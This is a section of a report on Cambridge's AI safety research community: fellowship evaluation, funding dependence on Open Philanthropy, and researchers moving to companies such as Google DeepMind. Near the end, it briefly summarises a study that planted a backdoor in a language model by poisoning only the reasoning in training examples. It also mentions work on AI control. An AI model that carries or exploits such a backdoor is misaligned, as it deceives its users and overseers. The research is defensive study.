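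MATS, a larger fellowship, has published a more detailed analysis of its alumni. In it, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. So the programme seems to help people partly by making their existing ability visible to employers. That helps the person who gets the job, but it adds less to the field than teaching someone to do research they could not do before.

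MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys. Suppose 50 of a programme's 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 80% of them answer a survey but only 20% of the others do, there will be 40 replies from people in the field and 10 from the rest. The survey would then show 80% of alumni working in AI safety, although the true share is 50%.

Selection at admission is harder to correct for. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, and people admitted from such a competitive pool would often do well anyway. If 24 of 30 fellows work in AI safety a year later, but 18 of them would have done so without the fellowship, the programme added six researchers.

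A fair comparison needs similar people who did not take part. A programme could admit its clear favourites as usual, choose by lottery among the applicants it finds hardest to separate, and then follow everyone for a few years. One round would be too small. If each group had 30 people, and 18 of those admitted worked in the field compared with 12 of the others, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 45. Four rounds with the same results would narrow the interval to between 8 and 32.

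Even then, some of the unlucky applicants would join another fellowship, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Jobs are also a doubtful measure. If an institute has one vacancy and an ERA fellow gets it ahead of an equally good candidate, the fellow's career benefits but the field still has the same number of researchers. It would be better, though much more expensive, to have experienced researchers judge both groups' later work without knowing who had been admitted.

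### Companies and funders

Some critics think these programmes supply staff to the companies whose products create the risk. According to the alumni analysis, an estimated 4.5% of the people counted, around 30, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. This small share comes from a quick count that relied partly on AI tools. It also leaves out people on safety teams, whom some critics would want to include because they believe those teams also help companies build more powerful systems.

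The companies' influence goes beyond recruitment. ERA has had mentors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one fellow credits ERA with a push to get research "in front of folks at frontier companies". Geodesic chooses projects that companies could adopt easily, and its advisers work at the same three firms. The usual defence of these ties is that research on training does little good unless the people who train the largest models use it. Geodesic adds that staying outside the companies lets it publish everything, so other researchers can check its work. This is a good defence for work on how to train a model, but a weaker one for questions the companies might prefer nobody asked, such as whether to build the model at all. A programme that depends on their staff as mentors may attract fewer projects on such questions.

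The programmes' dependence on one funder, Open Philanthropy, is easier to document. Its grants include £164,884 for CAISH (*Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs*) and £717,807 over three years for Meridian (*Meridian Operating Costs*). ERA received £661,720 in 2023 (*Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*), after earlier support in 2022. A later grant to ERA is listed as £809,000, although the dollar figure beside it implies about £650,000. Excluding the 2022 support, the four grants total between £2.2 million and £2.4 million.

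Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could pay for a student's first course, fellowship and desk, and then for the student's own research. The first visiting researchers at Meridian spent their week writing proposals to Open Philanthropy. If the funder's priorities changed, every stage could lose funding at once, and people hoping for its grants have a reason to choose topics it favours.

Defenders can reply that few others were willing to pay for this work, and that the situation is improving. Geodesic's early support from the AI Security Institute, including computing resources, was worth about three times its founders' grant from Open Philanthropy, and another philanthropic fund provided seed money. But this wider support went to a research team that already had results. Earlier-stage courses and fellowships have less to offer a government or a company, so they are likely to stay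 dependent for longer.

ERA's change of direction shows how hard it is to detect a funder's influence. The 2023 grant was for research on existential risks in general, while Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* was for reducing risks from AI. ERA attributed its move towards AI to the talent in Cambridge and the success of its AI alumni. These sensible reasons would also have appealed to a funder that already wanted more work on AI.

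## People leaving for companies, government and other universities, and people returning

Fellowships and courses bring people into AI safety research, but many who trained in Cambridge's departments now work elsewhere. The usual term for this, "brain drain", covers at least four kinds of move, which have different effects on the university.

### Four kinds of move

In a *permanent departure*, an established academic leaves for good. The university can usually appoint a successor, unless the post depended on that person's grants. Someone in a *dual post* works for a company or government while keeping a university job, so the university still gets some of their time but has no vacancy to fill. A *secondment* is a temporary loan to another employer, with a job to return to. Krueger's six months in government came close to this, but the later move to Montreal was a permanent departure. *Ordinary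 dispersal* refers to students leaving when they graduate and postdocs leaving when their contracts end.

Departures are probably far more common than returns. The Machine Learning Group has roughly 32 students and postdocs. If they stay for four years on average, about eight leave each year even if the group stays the same size.

Bhatt lists seven former students and research staff from Cambridge and the Turing. Three went on to do PhDs at Duke, Harvard and ETH Zurich, two joined companies, one took a postdoc job at Northumbria and one started a master's degree at Cambridge. Dan Ley, who went to Harvard, had worked on the CLUE method for explaining uncertainty. Varun Babbar, who went to Duke, had worked on giving experts short lists of likely answers. People also leave for safety organisations. Szablewski, a recent computer science graduate, joined LASR Labs in London in January 2026 to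 do technical safety research.

### Who went where

The table gives some of the best-documented cases among more established researchers, with their latest known roles.

| Person | Role at Cambridge | Role elsewhere | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Professor of information engineering | Vice-president at Google DeepMind | Dual post |
| Samuel Albanie | Assistant professor until leaving | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | Permanent departure |
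| Jatinder Singh | Principal research associate until leaving | Professor at Duisburg-Essen, in Germany | Permanent departure |
| Ilia Shumailov | PhD student | Oxford, then Google DeepMind, now founding a company | Dispersal |
| Yiren Zhao | PhD student, then college research fellow | Assistant professor at Imperial College London and company co-founder | Dispersal |
| Yarin Gal | PhD student, then college research fellow | Professor at Oxford and research director at the AI Security Institute | Dispersal, then a dual post outside Cambridge |
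| Henry Shevlin | Associate director of CFI | Google DeepMind, from May 2026 | Unclear |
| Umang Bhatt | PhD student, later assistant professor | New York University and the Turing | Return |

Ghahramani has held more than one company job alongside his professorship. An old profile from St John's College, Cambridge, *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*, lists him as both professor and chief scientist at Uber. A newer one from MIT Technology Review, *Zoubin Ghahramani*, gives his title at Google DeepMind.

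Albanie is the clearest case of a company recruiting a Cambridge academic. According to MATS's *Samuel Albanie*, Albanie works at Google DeepMind on *scalable oversight*, finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Shevlin may be a second case. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* says that Shevlin will work at Google DeepMind on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. It is unclear whether Shevlin will keep a post at CFI.

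Shumailov went from a PhD at Cambridge to a research fellowship at Oxford, and then to Google DeepMind, according to *Ilia Shumailov*, a profile from OATML, Gal's research group at Oxford. Shumailov is now building an AI security company and still uses a Computer Laboratory email address.

Gal also left for Oxford after a PhD and a college fellowship. The AI Security Institute's page *Yarin Gal* still lists Gal as research director, so Gal now divides time between Oxford and the government. Zhao moved to Imperial in 2022 and in September 2025 co-founded Sequrity AI, which works on securing AI agents. Singh led a Computer Laboratory group working across computer science and law, according to RC Trust's *Prof. Jat Singh*, before taking the chair in Germany.

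### Pay, computers and contracts

The University of Cambridge offered £46,735 to £59,139 for CBL's permanent machine learning post in 2025. The best evidence on company pay comes from the US. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records from 2001 to 2021. In the second half of that period, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Women averaged $113,000 and $77,000.

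The gap is much larger at the top. In 2021 the best-paid 1% earned about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities. The difference had grown fivefold since 2001.

Researchers who moved from a university to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. The same premium would raise the Cambridge salary range to about £76,000 to £96,000. The premium is from American data, but Cambridge faces higher offers even from the Turing, a publicly funded institute, whose language-modelling post of October 2026, a more senior job, started at £96,000.

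Some company offers are far above this range. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, cite a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Such offers are too rare to explain why a typical postdoc leaves.

Sanders and Schneier also cite evidence that company research jobs can pay roughly 20% less if they let people publish. A job that pays £100,000 and forbids publication could pay about £80,000 if it allowed it. Universities can offer the same freedom, but £59,139 is still well below £80,000. Sanders and Schneier would rather universities raised pay for students and postdocs and limited it for star professors. This might persuade more young researchers to stay, but it would do little to keep a lecturer whom a company particularly wants.

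Krueger's group could study mazes and proofs with very few GPUs, but studying how to supervise the most capable models is much harder without access to those models and the computers that run them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and Sanders and Schneier report that they were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Short contracts make people leave regardless of what companies pay. Vlachos, who leads a language research group in the Computer Laboratory, lists one postdoc who worked there from 2023 to 2024 and is now an assistant professor in Singapore, and another who worked there from 2021 to 2023. Zhao's college fellowship lasted from 2021 to 2022. Zhao and Singh both moved to more senior posts at other universities, so company pay doesn't obviously explain either move.

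### How many leave, and what they do next

Akcigit and colleagues found that 68% of American AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% between about 2010 and the early 2020s. Over ten years, a group would lose about 20% of its researchers at the lower rate and about 29% at the higher rate. Among those under 40, 6.6% left in 2021.

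In these figures, Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers once they have published a paper, so a PhD student on a university's payroll who publishes, graduates and joins a company can count in the same way as a professor who resigns. Much of the outflow is therefore probably the usual departure of PhD students after they graduate. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry.

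Companies seem to attract the most successful young academics. According to Sanders and Schneier, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A ratio this large can arise when the veterans' chance of moving is very low. If it were 0.1%, for example, the highly cited younger researchers' chance would be 10%, and nine in ten of them would still stay that year.

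To measure what changes after a move, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Everyone in the comparison had changed jobs, which removes some of the differences between people who move and people who stay. They tracked each person from three years before the move to three years after it. The estimated effects on the logarithms of papers, patents and earnings were −1.04, 1.84 and 0.49, which convert to multiples as follows:

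$$e^{-1.04} \approx 0.35, \qquad e^{1.84} \approx 6.3, \qquad e^{0.49} \approx 1.63$$

A researcher who would otherwise have published ten papers published about three and a half after moving to industry. Patents rose more than sixfold, but from a low base, since the chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. The two groups had followed similar trends before the move, which makes the comparison more convincing. Still, people who had already decided to publish less may have been more likely to choose industry.

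Jurowetzki and colleagues likewise found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved. An earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that researchers in industry received twice as many citations as academics. Both findings can be true because companies hire people whose work is already highly cited. Their work can become less influential after they move and still be more influential than the average academic's.

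### Do departures harm safety research?

The case that they do depends on three claims about the person who leaves:

1. They would have done comparable safety research if they had stayed.
2. Nobody replaces them.
3. Their students lose supervision.

Albanie would probably have continued with safety research at Cambridge, and the move seems mainly to have changed where that research happened. Albanie co-wrote the survey of 18 unsolved problems with Anwar and Krueger, and argued for putting research effort into the risks of continued AI progress in a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Albanie* profile. Albanie's safety research continued after the move, and the bibliography *Samuel Albanie* lists 2025 papers that include "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" and "Control Tax", which is about the price of keeping AI in check.

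However, that depends on the employer's continued support. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was not part of the Cambridge groups, left Google DeepMind after about seven years at Google. He explained in *career update* that DeepMind's leadership no longer seemed to support high-impact research on security and privacy.

The fall in publications is also an imperfect measure of lost safety research. Someone at a company might fix a serious fault in a widely used model without writing a paper about it. The public would benefit, but other researchers could not check the method or build on it. Akcigit and colleagues think universities are well placed for long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons.

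Whether anyone replaces a departing academic can matter more than how much that person publishes afterwards. Suppose a lecturer would have published ten safety papers at Cambridge over the next five years, but moves to a company and publishes 3.5. If a successor arrives after a year and publishes two safety papers a year, that adds eight, for a total of 11.5. If the successor works on something else, the total is only 3.5. The first total overstates the gain, because the successor might have written some of the same papers elsewhere.

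Cambridge has had mixed success in replacing the researchers it has lost. Mullins has carried on some of Anderson's security research, and Zilka's appointment added a permanent post in responsible machine learning. The loss is clearest in alignment, where no comparable appointment has followed Krueger's departure.

The best evidence about students comes from Gofman and Jin's study of start-ups, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022). They counted 211 full or partial departures of AI academics from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. In 149 of these, the academic took a job in industry, and in the other 62 the academic founded a company. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured staff four to six years before students graduated was associated with nearly 5% fewer graduates founding AI companies and about 20% less early funding for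 those who did.

Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin conclude that departures mainly harmed students who arrived too late to learn from the professor. The universities still attracted as many PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships, so a fall in applicant quality does not seem to explain the result. If alignment research works the same way, Krueger's existing students lost less than people who might have joined the group later. But founding a company is only a rough stand-in for doing good safety research, even if both require specialised knowledge.

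Follow-up research summarised in Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* found that professors who kept a university affiliation while working in industry had a worse effect on students than those who left completely. One reason given is that the outside job distracts them from teaching. Nobody has published a similar study of Cambridge. Ghahramani shares the leadership of the robust AI programme with Huszár, which may reduce the problem there.

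Some people also continue to supervise Cambridge students after they leave. Zhao is still a visiting researcher in the Computer Laboratory and accepts undergraduate and master's project students only from Imperial and Cambridge.

### Influence from elsewhere

Defenders of these moves argue that alumni take Cambridge's methods to places with more influence. Research on uncertainty supports this well. "Plex", a 2022 paper that Zoubin Ghahramani and Gal wrote with colleagues at Google and elsewhere, tested whether large models were reliable on 11 types of task, using 36 datasets. One type was *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. Gal and Ghahramani had earlier proposed a similar form of deferral using dropout, but the Plex tests used models trained on up to 4 billion examples.

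The security researchers have kept working together across institutions. Hanna Foerster, Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins, Gal and others tried to plant a backdoor in a language model by altering only the reasoning in its training examples, not the questions or final answers. They succeeded in planting the backdoor, but getting it to change the model's answers was surprisingly hard because the model often recovered partway through its reasoning. Mullins was still at Cambridge, so the collaboration could bring at least some of what former colleagues had learned elsewhere back to the Computer Laboratory.

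Gal's government post is better evidence of his personal influence than of the spread of Cambridge's methods. In August 2025 Gal and researchers from Oxford, the AI Security Institute and the research group EleutherAI reported a way to make openly available models safer by filtering harmful knowledge out of their training data. The models then resisted later attempts to add such knowledge, according to Christ Church, Oxford's *OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY* (2025). This could matter a great deal for reducing the risk from biological weapons, but it owes little to dropout or Bayesian networks.

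Company research also gets more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Part of the difference may exist because companies hire or fund people whose work would have been highly cited anyway. The argument that researchers gain influence by joining companies has a similar weakness, because if Albanie had turned down the DeepMind job, someone with the same concerns might have taken it.

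Companies can also influence research at Cambridge without hiring anyone away. A Google fellowship paid for Gal's PhD, according to *Yarin Gal*, a biography from the Peruvian university UCSP. Google DeepMind and the Leverhulme Trust, a charity, supported Bhatt's research through CFI.

### Coming back

Bhatt is the clearest example of a return. After the Cambridge PhD, Bhatt worked at New York University and the Turing, then came back as an assistant professor, although sources disagree about whether Bhatt still holds the post. King's College, Cambridge, lists Bhatt as a fellow in computer science. In May 2026 Bhatt was expecting four new PhD students, one shared with Weller, and planning a Trustworthy AI Laboratory.

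Returning from a company may be harder than returning from another university. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the American researchers who moved to industry stayed there for the next five years. Bhatt returned to Cambridge from another university and so probably did not have to give up company pay. Shumailov left Google DeepMind to start a company rather than return to a university.
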